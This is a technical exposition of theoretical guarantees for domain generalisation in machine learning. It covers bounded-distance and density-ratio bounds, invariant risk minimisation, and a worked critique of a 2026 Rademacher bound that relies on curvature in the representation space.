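Benchmark designers choose their domains by hand. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) counts four domains each in PACS and two other standard image collections, and six in a larger one. Its own collection has about 232,000 photographs in 80 categories, with ten domains common to all categories, such as grass, water and dim light. Designers pick such domains to be unlike each other, whereas independent draws would sometimes produce two that are almost the same. Holding out a domain at random from the list gives some information about average performance over that list, but none about performance on watercolours or X-rays. Zhang and colleagues call the usual practice of holding out one domain a compromise forced by the small number available, because it tests each trained model on only one new distribution.

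Change over time also breaks the assumption. Suppose a hospital has 20 yearly archives, and the risk of some predictor rises steadily from 0.11 in the first year to 0.30 in the twentieth. Its average over the archives is 0.205, but next year's risk will be 0.31 if the trend continues. Adding older archives would make the estimate of the past average more precise but no closer to next year's risk. Neighbouring years also resemble each other, so 20 of them carry less information than 20 independent draws.

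An adversary is even worse, because it chooses the domain based on the predictor. A spam filter that does badly on only one kind of mail in ten may have a low transfer risk, but a spammer can send that kind every time.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, make the more abstract objection that nobody has rigorously defined a probability distribution over all possible domains, since the space of domains is infinite-dimensional. This seems overstated. Statisticians have worked with random probability distributions since the 1970s, and an environment with a finite list of domains needs no special mathematics. It is harder to establish whether real domains behave like draws from such an environment. Wang and colleagues avoid this question by bounding the risk on any single target domain, which requires some measure of how far the target is from the training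 data.

### Domains within a bounded distance

Gouk and colleagues measure resemblance with integral probability metrics. Choose a set $G$ of functions of an example. The distance between two domains is the largest difference in average value that any function in $G$ shows between them:

$$d_G(P,P')=\sup_{g\in G}\big|\mathbb{E}_P\,g-\mathbb{E}_{P'}\,g\big|.$$

If $G$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this distance is the total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two domains. It is 1 for photographs and sketches, because no image is both. A smaller $G$ gives a smaller distance. The smallest $G$ that works here is the set of losses $\ell\circ F$, for which the distance is the largest difference between the two domains in the risk of any predictor in $F$.

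Now assume that $G$ contains these losses and that no two domains in the environment are more than $\sigma$ apart. A predictor's risk on a new domain $P$ is then at most $\sigma$ above its risk on each training domain, and so at most $\sigma$ above the average of those risks. The example-level half of the earlier proof bounds that average. Together they show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

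$$L_P(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+\sigma+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}.$$

Gouk and colleagues state this result for the transfer risk, but the argument also applies to each individual domain in the environment. The confidence term depends only on the total number of examples $mn$. This is correct here, unlike in their bound for covariate shift, because the gap between domains is at most $\sigma$ whichever domains are drawn.

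The argument also does not assume that the domains are drawn at random. It works for hand-picked training domains, yearly archives, and a test domain that an adversary selects after seeing the predictor, provided the test domain lies within $\sigma$ of every training domain. Only the examples within each domain must be drawn independently.

Mixtures give a simple case where $\sigma$ is known. Suppose every hospital serves the same two groups of patients, with distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and the share $\alpha$ of the first group varies between 0.4 and 0.6. For two hospitals with shares $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$,

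$$L_P(f)-L_{P'}(f)=(\alpha-\alpha')\,\big(L_{Q_1}(f)-L_{Q_2}(f)\big).$$

Each group's share of patients differs by at most 0.2 between hospitals, and a predictor's risk differs by at most 1 between the groups, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.2. The closer a predictor's risks in the two groups, the less its overall risk varies between hospitals. If its risks are 0.05 in one group and 0.25 in the other, its overall risk changes by at most $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

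For linear predictors with weight norm $B$, the penalty for random domains is $2B/\sqrt n$, which falls below $\sigma$ once $n$ exceeds $(2B/\sigma)^2$. With $B=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the crossover is at 100 domains. The assumption about distance gives a better limit on the average gap than the assumption of random draws only below that number. If the bound has to hold with 95 per cent confidence, random draws also need a confidence term, which moves the crossover to about 260 domains even with the tighter bound by Blanchard and colleagues and plenty of examples.

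Both limits are loose in this example. If four training hospitals have shares drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6, their mean share differs from the true mean by about 0.023 on average. The expected gap is at most that large, while the general penalties are 0.2 and 1.

With a constant $\sigma$ in place of the domain-level penalty, the bound no longer favours a simpler class for new domains than for old ones. In the earlier example with 100 domains, the penalty $0.2B$ lowered the best weight norm from 3.2 to 0.8, and replacing it with a constant returns the best norm to 3.2. $\sigma$ is constant across classes if it is a total variation distance. If it is instead the largest difference in risk within the class, it can be larger for larger classes, which again gives some reason to prefer simpler ones.

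Gouk and colleagues also give a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm. In their construction, all domains share a common part with weight $1-\sigma$, and the rest is the hard covariate-shift problem used before. This multiplies the domain-level part of the old lower bound by $\sigma$. The printed formula again needs to be halved. They conclude that with few domains the lower bound is close to ERM's upper bound, which leaves little room to improve on ERM.

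ERM's guarantee and the lower bound differ by about a factor of four. Suppose the common part is one input with a known label, each domain otherwise repeats one of $2n$ further inputs, and the class can label all these inputs arbitrarily. The learner has to guess at least half of the $2n$ labels, so its excess risk is at least $\sigma/4$. For $\sigma=0.2$, no method can guarantee an excess risk below 0.05 in this case, while ERM's guarantee is 0.2 plus the example-level penalty.

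### Building the resemblance into the predictor

Two domains can look different and still be close for a particular class of predictors. For example, if each domain shows the same objects at a different position in the image, the total variation distance between domains may be 1, but a classifier that ignores position has the same risk in all of them.

Gouk and colleagues generalise this to any group of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that turn one domain into another. If transforming the inputs changes the expected loss of every predictor in the class by at most $\varepsilon$, then each predictor's risk differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between domains, and $\sigma$ can be set to $\varepsilon$. The designer can therefore make $\sigma$ small by choosing a suitable class, without changing the data.

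An experiment tested the idea on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, placed in a grid of 64 by 64. Each of the 1,369 possible positions was a domain. Each domain also had its own rotation of up to 45 degrees, which was applied to a digit with a fixed probability. The experiment compared a plain fully connected network with a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions, so that shifts barely affect its output. The total number of training images was the same regardless of the number of domains.

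The convolutional network needed very few training domains to approach its best performance when rotations were rare, and more as they became common. This fits the theory, because if a network's predictions were completely unaffected by position, two domains in which 20 per cent of digits are rotated could differ in risk by at most 0.2. The plain network approached its best performance much more slowly, at the same rate for every rotation probability. The comparison used three random seeds, and the two networks differ in more than their response to shifts, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not isolate the cause of the difference in performance.

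The invariance has to hold for every predictor in a class fixed before training. Selecting predictors from a large class because their risk is the same on all training domains does not ensure invariance, since the risks may match by chance. Suppose the class has 1,000 predictors, each with a risk of 0 in a random half of all domains and 1 in the rest, independently of the others. On five training domains, about 31 of them will have a risk of 0 every time, although each has a transfer risk of one half. Data from another source can be used to learn the invariance, because the class is then fixed before the training data arrive.

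Wang and colleagues give an example in which every training domain shows black cats and white dogs. Colour predicts the label in all of these domains, but it predicts the wrong label in a domain with white cats and black dogs.

### Domains with a bounded density ratio

The other strict setting in the 2024 paper requires covariate shift and a number $\rho\ge1$ such that no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, so any input that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them. The example with two groups of patients also meets this condition. Each group's share is between 0.4 and 0.6 in every hospital, so $\rho$ is at most 1.5.

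Suppose that no kind of input is more than $\rho$ times as common in one domain as in another. Because losses are never negative and the labelling rule is the same everywhere, a predictor's risk in one domain is then at most $\rho$ times its risk in any other. For example, if $\rho=2$ and a kind of input makes up 10 per cent of a new domain, it makes up at least 5 per cent of each training domain, so a predictor that handles it badly will already make errors there.

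The excess-risk bound follows in three steps. As in the earlier proofs, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most the expected difference between the transfer risk and the training loss of its chosen predictor $\hat f$. The transfer risk is at most $\rho$ times the average true risk on the training domains. That average exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity, in expectation. Putting these together gives

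$$\mathbb{E}\,L_E(\hat f)-L_E(f^*)\;\le\;2\rho\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)+(\rho-1)\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat L(\hat f).$$

The bound depends on the number of domains only through the total number of examples, so a single domain can suffice. For linear predictors with $B=5$, a million examples from one hospital, $\rho=3$ and a training loss of 0.01, the bound is $0.03+0.02=0.05$.

The next table applies all three penalties to the two groups of patients, for linear predictors with $B=1$ and a training loss of 0.02. It leaves out the example-level penalty, which the density-ratio bound multiplies by 1.5.

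| Training domains | Random draws, $2B/\sqrt n$ | Bounded distance, $\sigma$ | Bounded ratio, $(\rho-1)\times0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The numbers in the last column are small because the training loss is small. A density ratio of at most $\rho$ also limits the total variation distance to $(\rho-1)/(\rho+1)$, so the bounded-distance theorem applies too. That theorem gives the better bound when the training loss is high.

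In this setting, a class that is too simple can cause errors that more training data doesn't fix. Suppose one group of patients should always get the label $+1$ and the other $-1$, but the class contains only the two constant predictors. If the first group makes up 60 per cent of the training data, ERM picks $+1$ for everyone and has an error of 0.4. In a hospital where that group makes up 40 per cent, the error rises to 0.6, exactly $\rho$ times as much. If the class also contained the correct rule, the error could be zero in both cases. Gouk and colleagues therefore stress that the class must contain a good approximation to the true labelling rule, whereas under covariate shift alone they recommend strong regularisation.

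If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random and $\rho=3$, the last term of the bound is about 0.2 however many examples there are. A small change to the proof removes this term when some predictor in the class makes the best possible prediction for every input. Any other predictor's expected loss is then at least as large at each input. Because this extra loss is never negative, it can grow by at most a factor of $\rho$ between domains, like the loss itself, so the expected excess risk is at most $2\rho\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{mn}(\ell\circ F)$.

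Gouk and colleagues suggest that the theorem applies well to deep networks, which often fit their training data perfectly. Even with a perfect fit, the bound is vacuous for a model class that could fit random labels equally well.

The paper's lower bound for this setting uses an environment with only one domain, which satisfies the condition for every $\rho$. The classical lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{mn}$ therefore applies, again with a missing factor of one half. It matches the rate of the upper bound when the training loss is negligible.

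The condition is demanding. The photographs and sketches in PACS have an infinite density ratio, because no photograph is a sketch. Even mild differences multiply. If 100 independent features each have a ratio of 1.1, some combination of them is about 13,800 times as likely in one domain as in the other. The assumption suits PACS much less than it suits domains that contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, as hospitals may.

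### Measuring the distance to the target

Many other bounds leave the resemblance between domains unassumed and add a term for it. Zhang and colleagues prove a typical one. Let $D$ be the largest change between training and test inputs in how much any two predictors in the class disagree, and let $C$ be the disagreement between the training and test labelling rules, measured on whichever set of inputs makes it smaller. If the loss satisfies the triangle inequality and the class contains both rules, then

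$$\text{test risk}\;\le\;\text{training risk}+D+C.$$

The predictor disagrees with the training rule on the test inputs by at most the training risk plus $D$. Replacing the training rule with the test rule adds at most the disagreement between the two rules on the test inputs. Making this replacement on the training inputs first gives the same bound with the disagreement between the rules measured on the training inputs, so the bound can use the smaller of the two disagreements.

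They estimated both terms by training networks on two randomly chosen domains and two others as the target:

| Collection | Input shift $D$ | Label disagreement $C$ | $D+C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.76 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.55 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.49 |

As an error rate, the sum for PACS is only slightly better than the 0.86 expected from random guessing among seven categories. The estimate of $C$ is also questionable. People give a photographed dog and a sketched dog the same label, so the labelling rules should hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues estimated each rule with a network trained on one set of domains and tested it on the other, so their estimate mostly measures how badly a network transfers, which the bound is supposed to predict.

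With the estimates for PACS, their matching lower bound implies that any model with no training errors must misclassify at least 21 per cent of test images. But in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, networks tested on the PACS photographs after training on the other three domains misclassified only about 4 per cent. Although the two results use different choices of domains, the gap is large enough to suggest that the estimates describe particular networks more than the domains.

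*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) splits the shift between domains into changes in how common each label is and changes in what each class looks like. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy ones. If 5 per cent of patients are sick in the training hospitals, its risk there is 0.034. If 20 per cent are sick in a new hospital, and the patients are otherwise similar, each class's share changes by 0.15. The bound therefore adds $0.15\times0.30+0.15\times0.02=0.048$, for a total of 0.082, while the true risk is 0.076. Calculating the added term requires the new hospital's rate of disease, which public statistics might supply, but none of its patient records.

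The part for appearance uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that features must move to turn one distribution into another. Nobody can compute this for an unseen domain, so Yeom and colleagues bound it by the diameter of the feature space plus a training loss that pulls images of the same class together across domains. No Wasserstein distance can exceed that diameter, so their bound is never tighter than the diameter alone. It therefore cannot justify the training loss, whatever the method achieves in practice.

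Another bound compares the target with the closest mixture of training domains. If the target is exactly such a mixture, the distance is zero and the target risk is at most that of the worst training domain. For example, if the training hospitals have shares of 0.4 and 0.6, a new hospital with a share of 0.5 can be a mixture of them, but one with a share of 0.7 cannot. More varied training domains widen the range of possible mixtures, which is one argument for adding them.

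Wang and colleagues tested artificial diversity with MixStyle, which blends the visual styles of images from different domains without adding images. Adding three blended domains to the three original ones raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 62.3 to 78.1 per cent on a collection of digits and from 75.1 to 79.3 per cent on PACS. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, accuracy rose only from 61.9 to 62.8 per cent.

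One bound tries to account for both the diversity of the training domains and the invariance of features. It sorts the features that a network computes into three kinds: those with the same distribution in every domain, those with the same distribution across the training domains but a different one in some target domain, and those that already vary between training domains. Training methods that align the domains can remove the terms for the third kind. The second kind keeps a separate term, which more diverse training domains may reduce.

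The idea is sensible, but the mathematics doesn't fully capture it. The definitions compare the distribution of each feature without the labels. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, half the animals are black both in the training domains and in the target, so colour counts as truly invariant even though its relationship to the labels has reversed. The term for seemingly stable features is also an integral over all their possible values, not weighted by probability, so it is infinite for a standard logistic classifier on unbounded features.

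Stability-based bounds replace the complexity of the class with the sensitivity of the algorithm. An algorithm is $\beta$-stable if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most $\beta$. Wang and colleagues give a version of their bound in which stability limits the gap caused by the sample, while the terms for domain shift remain. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, instead considers how much the training loss of a fixed predictor changes when a whole domain is replaced, and adds an average distance from the training domains to the target. Zheng writes of this distance that "there is nothing we can do about this term".

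The sampling part of Zheng's bound shrinks too fast to be correct. If there are 100 domains with one example each, and a predictor's losses are fair coin tosses, then replacing a domain changes the training loss by at most 0.01. The stated inequality then limits the probability of a deviation of 0.05 or more to $e^{-5000}$, but the actual probability is about 18 per cent. McDiarmid's inequality, applied correctly to whole domains, gives only the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ here.

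Across these bounds, the same kind of quantity is missing when there are no data from the target:

| Bound | Available from the training domains | Requires knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gouk and colleagues, bounded distance | Training loss, complexity | Whether the target lies within $\sigma$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training loss | Input shift and label disagreement |
| Yeom and colleagues | Risk for each label | Label frequencies and feature distance |
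| Wang and colleagues | Training loss, complexity, distances between training domains | Distance to the target, shift in seemingly stable features, label disagreement |
| Zheng | Training loss, stability | Average distance to the target |

Distances between training domains can substitute for the unknown distances to a new domain only if something links the new domain to the training domains. Drawing all the domains independently from one distribution is one such link. Suppose there are 101 training domains, and 100 of them form 50 separate pairs. The probability that the distance between the remaining domain and a new one exceeds all 50 observed distances is at most $1/51$, or about 2 per cent. The largest observed distance is therefore a usable $\sigma$ for most new domains, but this argument brings back the assumption of random draws, which the other bounds were meant to avoid. Estimating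 the distances also takes many examples per domain when the class is rich.

### What causal assumptions offer instead

Causal approaches do not limit how far apart domains may be. They assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere, while other features may have any relationship with it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of cows and camels. The animal's shape is a stable guide to its label, but a network that relies on the background, usually pasture for cows and desert for camels, fails on cows at the beach.

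Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a predictor to be optimal in every training domain at once. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, this means that multiplying the predictor's output by a constant must not lower its risk in any domain. Suppose labels are $\pm1$ and colour agrees with the label in 90 per cent of cases in one domain and 80 per cent in another. Under the squared loss, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.8 times the colour signal in the first domain and 0.6 times in the second. No single multiple is optimal in both, so colour fails the test. If shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of cases in every domain, it passes, because the best multiple is always 0.5.

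ERM pools the two domains, where colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time overall, so it relies on colour. In a test domain where colour agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time, a predictor based on colour alone has an error of 0.9, against 0.25 for one based on shape. Training on more examples from the same two domains doesn't change this. Ahuja and colleagues proved for linear models that ERM keeps using such features even with infinite data, when the features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it.

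This is consistent with the earlier theorem that ERM approaches the best predictor in the class as domains are added. That theorem concerns the average risk over an environment, and if colour agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time on average, a predictor that uses colour does have the lower average risk. IRM is instead designed to minimise the worst-case risk over all domains that share the stable relationship, including domains that an environment would almost never produce.

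Under covariate shift, the two methods reach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. Their bounds differ by about 4 per cent for a class of a million predictors. When the label has hidden causes or effects, Ahuja and colleagues proved that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for IRM to come within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal predictor.

The proof requires the stable relationship to be linear or polynomial, and the training domains to differ in enough directions. For $k$ input features and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of training domains has to grow like $k^p$. With 100 features and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 domains.

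Their experiments used coloured handwritten digits with the agreement rates above, and only two training domains. IRM did better than ERM in the three versions where colour was an effect of the label, shared a cause with it, or both. In the shared-cause version, however, IRM's error was 0.45, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.70 for ERM. Neither method was clearly better under covariate shift. ERM did better in the similar experiments by Wang, Wu and Zhang, where the colour signal cancelled across the training domains.

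The loss of accuracy can be larger on photographs. In two tests on NICO++, Zhang and colleagues found that IRM classified 68 and 70 per cent of images from unseen domains correctly, compared with 78 and 79 per cent for a network trained on the pooled data. One possible reason, described in *DivIL*, is that strong constraints can also remove useful detail from the stable features when there are few training domains.

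## A 2026 bound that uses the geometry of the space of domains

In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang and colleagues keep the assumption that domains are independent draws from an environment, and use the closeness of the domains to reduce the confidence term that covers unlucky draws. When domains resemble each other, a simpler alternative is to add the distance between them to the training loss.

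Wang and colleagues criticize earlier theory for treating a domain like an ordinary data point. A domain is a whole probability distribution, and distributions form an infinite-dimensional space in which some pairs are close together and others far apart. Earlier proofs exchange one domain for another without accounting for the distance between them. The paper argues that such "geometry-free" theories cannot explain what makes new domains harder than new examples.

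A bound that ignores geometry can still be valid, because McDiarmid's inequality holds for independent draws from any set, however complicated, as long as replacing one draw changes the result by a limited amount. Geometry can help only by lowering that limit. The 2022 theorem already had a separate confidence term for domains like the one in the 2026 bound, although the 2026 paper's baseline, the 2024 bound by Gouk and colleagues, does not.

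### Distance, closeness and curvature

In this paper, an encoder turns each input into a point in a representation space, for example five numbers for each image. A domain is a distribution of these points, and the same rule labels the points in every domain.

The Wasserstein distance between two domains is the least average distance that points must travel to turn one into the other. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, illustrate the problem with ore that has to go from mines to factories at the lowest total cost. A transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much goes from each place $z$ to each place $z'$, and

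$$W_1(P,P')=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\,d(z,z'),\qquad W_2(P,P')=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\,d(z,z')^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If $P$ has all its points at 0, and $P'$ has half at 0 and half at 2, then $W_1=1$ and $W_2\approx1.41$. $W_1$ never exceeds $W_2$. Unlike total variation, both distances depend on how far points move. Shifting every point by 0.01 gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.01, but the total variation can be 1.

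Wang and colleagues compare every domain with a reference distribution $\nu$, the average of all domains in the environment. Let $\rho(z)$ be the number of times more common the point $z$ is in a domain than in $\nu$. The closeness constant $C$ is the average of $\rho^2$ over $\nu$, for the domain where this average is largest. If all domains are identical, $C=1$. The paper's measure of invariance is

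$$\mathrm{Inv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}},$$

which grows as the domains approach $\nu$.

Suppose the representations of patients lie on a unit sphere, with one group of patients spread evenly over the northern half and another over the southern half. The northern group's share of patients varies between 0.4 and 0.6 across hospitals and averages 0.5, so $\nu$ is uniform. In a hospital where that share is 0.6, $\rho$ is 1.2 in the north and 0.8 in the south. This gives $C=1.04$ and an invariance of 5. Domains that don't overlap make $C$ much larger. If the environment consists of the four PACS domains with equal probability, and their representations don't overlap, $C=4$. A disjoint domain with probability 0.01 makes $C$ at least 100.

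The last ingredient is curvature. Two people who set out side by side on a sphere and walk straight ahead come closer together, while on a flat plane they stay the same distance apart. Lott and Villani, in *Ricci curvature for metric-measure spaces via optimal transport*, express curvature through distributions instead of walkers. Their condition uses the relative entropy $H(P)$, the average of $\ln\rho$ over $P$, which is zero if $P=\nu$ and positive otherwise. The space has curvature at least $K$ if any two distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$ are joined by a cheapest route on which, at every fraction $t$ of the way,

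$$H(P_t)\;\le\;(1-t)H(P_0)+tH(P_1)-\frac K2\,t(1-t)\,W_2(P_0,P_1)^2.$$

When a small cloud of points moves across a sphere with uniform $\nu$, it spreads out and then contracts again, so it resembles $\nu$ most midway. *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities for nearly radial measures* (2019) gives $K=d-2$ for the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. For radius $R$, the formula in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024) gives $K=(d-2)/R^2$, so smaller spheres are more curved.

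### From curvature to a confidence term

Replacing one of the $n$ training domains changes the largest domain-level gap by at most $1/n$ times the largest difference in risk between two domains. Wang and colleagues bound this difference by a chain of inequalities:

$$|L_P(f)-L_{P'}(f)|\le W_1(P,P')\le W_2(P,P')\le W_2(P,\nu)+W_2(P',\nu)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}.$$

The first inequality comes from Redko and colleagues. If moving a point in the representation space changes its loss by at most the distance moved, the average loss changes by at most the average distance moved. The third inequality uses $\nu$ as an intermediate point.

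Curvature enters in the last inequality, through a theorem by Lott and Villani. On the route from $P$ to $\nu$, the entropy ends at zero and is never negative, so the curvature condition gives

$$0\;\le\;(1-t)H(P)-\frac K2\,t(1-t)\,W_2(P,\nu)^2.$$

Dividing by $1-t$ and letting $t$ approach 1 gives $W_2(P,\nu)\le\sqrt{2H(P)/K}$. The entropy $H(P)$ is at most $\ln C$, which is at most $C-1$. For the hospital with a northern share of 0.6, $H(P)$ is 0.020, $\ln C$ is 0.039 and $C-1$ is 0.040.

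McDiarmid's inequality then gives a deviation of $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(n\,\mathrm{Inv}^2K)}$. The proof uses it once for the gap and once for the domain-level complexity, which counts double. With $S_j$ for the training set from domain $j$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$L_E(f)\le\hat L(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{P_1,\dots,P_n}(\ell\circ F)+\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat{\mathfrak R}_{S_j}(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}+6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n\,\mathrm{Inv}^2K}}.$$

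The theorem omits the constants 3 and 6, which are in the appendix. Nobody can compute the first complexity, which is the domain-level one for the actual training domains.

The terms for examples are weaker than in the earlier bounds because they shrink with $m$ rather than $mn$. The proof takes the largest gap in each domain separately and averages the results, so the worst predictor can differ between domains. For the blood laboratory with 1,000 patients and 100 cells each, using linear predictors with $B=1$ and the ramp loss, the two terms for examples add up to 0.66 at 95 per cent confidence, while the corresponding terms in $mn$ add up to 0.02. Increasing the number of patients to a million would not reduce the 0.66.

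For each of the $n$ domains, the proof also applies a bound that can fail with probability $\delta$, but it doesn't add up these probabilities. The conclusion still holds, because changing one of the $mn$ examples changes the average over domains by at most $1/(mn)$. The same argument would even justify replacing $m$ with $mn$ in the confidence term.

### When curvature helps

For losses between 0 and 1, replacing a domain changes the average risk by at most $1/n$ whatever the geometry. The limit from curvature, $2\sqrt2/(n\,\mathrm{Inv}\sqrt K)$, is lower only if

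$$K\cdot\mathrm{Inv}^2>8,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad C-1<\frac K8.$$

On a unit sphere in five dimensions, $K=3$ and $C-1$ must be below 0.375. At radius 5, $K$ falls to 0.12 and the limit on $C-1$ falls to 0.015. In the example with two groups of patients, the northern share could vary between about 19 and 81 per cent at radius 1, but only between about 44 and 56 per cent at radius 5. Four disjoint PACS domains have $C-1=3$, which is eight times the limit even at radius 1.

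The table shows these limits for the dimensions and the smallest and largest radii in the paper's experiments, as if each representation were a single sphere with uniform $\nu$.

| Image collection | Dimensions | Radius | $K$ | Curvature helps if $C-1$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 5 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| PACS | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Digits-DG | 10 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Digits-DG | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
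| Office-Home | 20 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.028 |
| Office-Home | 20 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The comparison with $1/n$ favors the curvature argument, because it uses a version of the older argument that ignores how close the domains are. The same constant $C$ limits the difference in risk without any geometry. The total variation between a domain and $\nu$ is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over $\nu$, which is at most half the square root of the average of $(\rho-1)^2$, and so at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{C-1}$. Two domains can therefore differ in risk by at most $\sqrt{C-1}$. The curvature argument gives $2\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$, which is smaller only if $K$ exceeds 8, whatever $C$ is, and no setting in the table has a $K$ that large.

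For three training hospitals from the sphere example, at 95 per cent confidence, the domain-level confidence term is 2.68 without any assumption about closeness. Curvature reduces it to 0.88, but closeness alone reduces it to 0.54.

### Shrinking the representation

Making an encoder's representation smaller does not necessarily improve the bound, even though it increases $K=(d-2)/R^2$. Shrinking a sphere from radius 5 to radius 1 raises $K$ by a factor of 25, but a linear classifier can multiply its weights by five, which leaves every prediction and every risk unchanged.

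The first step of the chain resolves the puzzle. Redko and colleagues assume that the loss has a norm of at most 1, and note that a larger norm $\lambda$ multiplies the distance. Wang and colleagues do not carry this condition over into their list of assumptions. In plain terms, $\lambda$ is the steepness of the loss, the fastest rate at which it changes with position. With steepness included, the difference in risk is at most

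$$2\lambda\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}.$$

Shrinking the representation fivefold and making the classifier five times steeper to compensate multiplies both $\lambda$ and $\sqrt K$ by five, so the limit stays the same. A smaller radius improves the bound only if something keeps the classifier from becoming steeper, such as a fixed cap on its weights.

Only the ratio $K/\lambda^2$ matters, then, and it can't be made arbitrarily large, because Lott and Villani also proved that any function of steepness $\lambda$ has a variance of at most $\lambda^2/K$ under $\nu$. Consider a predictor that always outputs 0, with labels 0 and 1 and the absolute difference as the loss. Its loss equals the label, so if the two labels are equally common, the variance of the loss is $\tfrac14$ and $K/\lambda^2$ is at most 4. The ratio would have to exceed 8 to improve on the argument from closeness alone. For two balanced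 classes, and any hypothesis class that contains this predictor, curvature therefore never improves on that argument. It could do so only if the rarer label made up less than about 15 per cent of cases.

### Does a mixture of spheres satisfy the condition?

Wang and colleagues found a single small sphere hard to train, because the points crowd together. Their experiments use several spheres with the same radius $R$ and separate centres that the network learns. For each image, the encoder picks a direction $u$ at random from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped cluster on the unit sphere, and produces weights $\pi_i$ for the centres $c_i$. The representation is

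$$z=R\,u+\sum_i\pi_i c_i.$$

They describe the result as a union of spheres that each have curvature $1/R^2$. The theorem, however, requires a lower limit on the curvature of the whole space together with $\nu$. Lott and Villani proved that no such limit exists unless the support of $\nu$ is convex, meaning that any two of its points are joined by a shortest path that stays inside it. A union of separate spheres is not convex, because no path within it leads from one sphere to another.

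The centres start at a distance of 3 from the origin, so they are at most 6 apart and spheres of radius 5 intersect. Spheres of radius 1 are separate when their centres are more than 2 apart, and training pushes the centres apart, so the setting with the highest nominal curvature is the most likely to violate the condition. Where spheres intersect, their union is not a smooth surface, and the formula for a single sphere does not apply either.

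The weights complicate this further because, unless one weight is 1 and the others are 0, $z$ lies on a sphere around a blend of the centres. With soft weights, the points can fill a region of flat space, where any positive $K$ has to come from the shape of $\nu$ rather than from $1/R^2$.

Even on a single sphere, $K$ depends on how the data spread out, because Lott and Villani's formula includes a correction for the density of $\nu$. If $\nu$ is one von Mises–Fisher cluster with concentration $\kappa$ on the unit sphere in five dimensions, the corrected value is $K=3-\kappa$. $K$ reaches zero at $\kappa=3$, when the cluster is still loose, with an average cosine of about 0.49 between its points and its centre, and the theorem doesn't cover tighter clusters.

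An advantage of separate spheres would be that each class could have its own, so labels would not jump between neighbouring points. If the support is in one piece and both labels occur, some points with different labels are arbitrarily close together. The loss of a constant predictor then jumps from 0 to 1 between such points, so its steepness is infinite. The theorem can therefore accommodate labels that change gradually, such as probabilities, but not ordinary class labels if the predictor class includes a constant predictor.

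### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested two predictions on three image collections with four domains each: PACS, Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images in 65 categories, and Digits-DG, which combines four sets of digits that differ in font, colour and background. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on some domains and tested it on another. They measured the test error on the new domain minus the average training error, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

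Wang and colleagues varied the curvature by training with radii of 5, 2 and 1 on PACS and Digits-DG, and 9, 7 and 5 on Office-Home, where smaller spheres left too little room for 65 categories. In most cases, the gap between test and training error fell as the radius shrank. The exception was the Photo domain of PACS, where the gap was small at every radius and showed no clear trend. They suggest that photographs may resemble one of the training domains. Another possible reason is that networks of this kind are usually pretrained on photographs.

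A smaller gap does not always mean better predictions. If training error rises from 1 to 10 per cent and test error from 25 to 28, the gap shrinks from 24 to 18 points while the classifier gets worse. Wang and colleagues report that training accuracy varied with the radius, and that they could not hold that accuracy fixed. They present the results as "supporting evidence rather than as a decisive causal validation".

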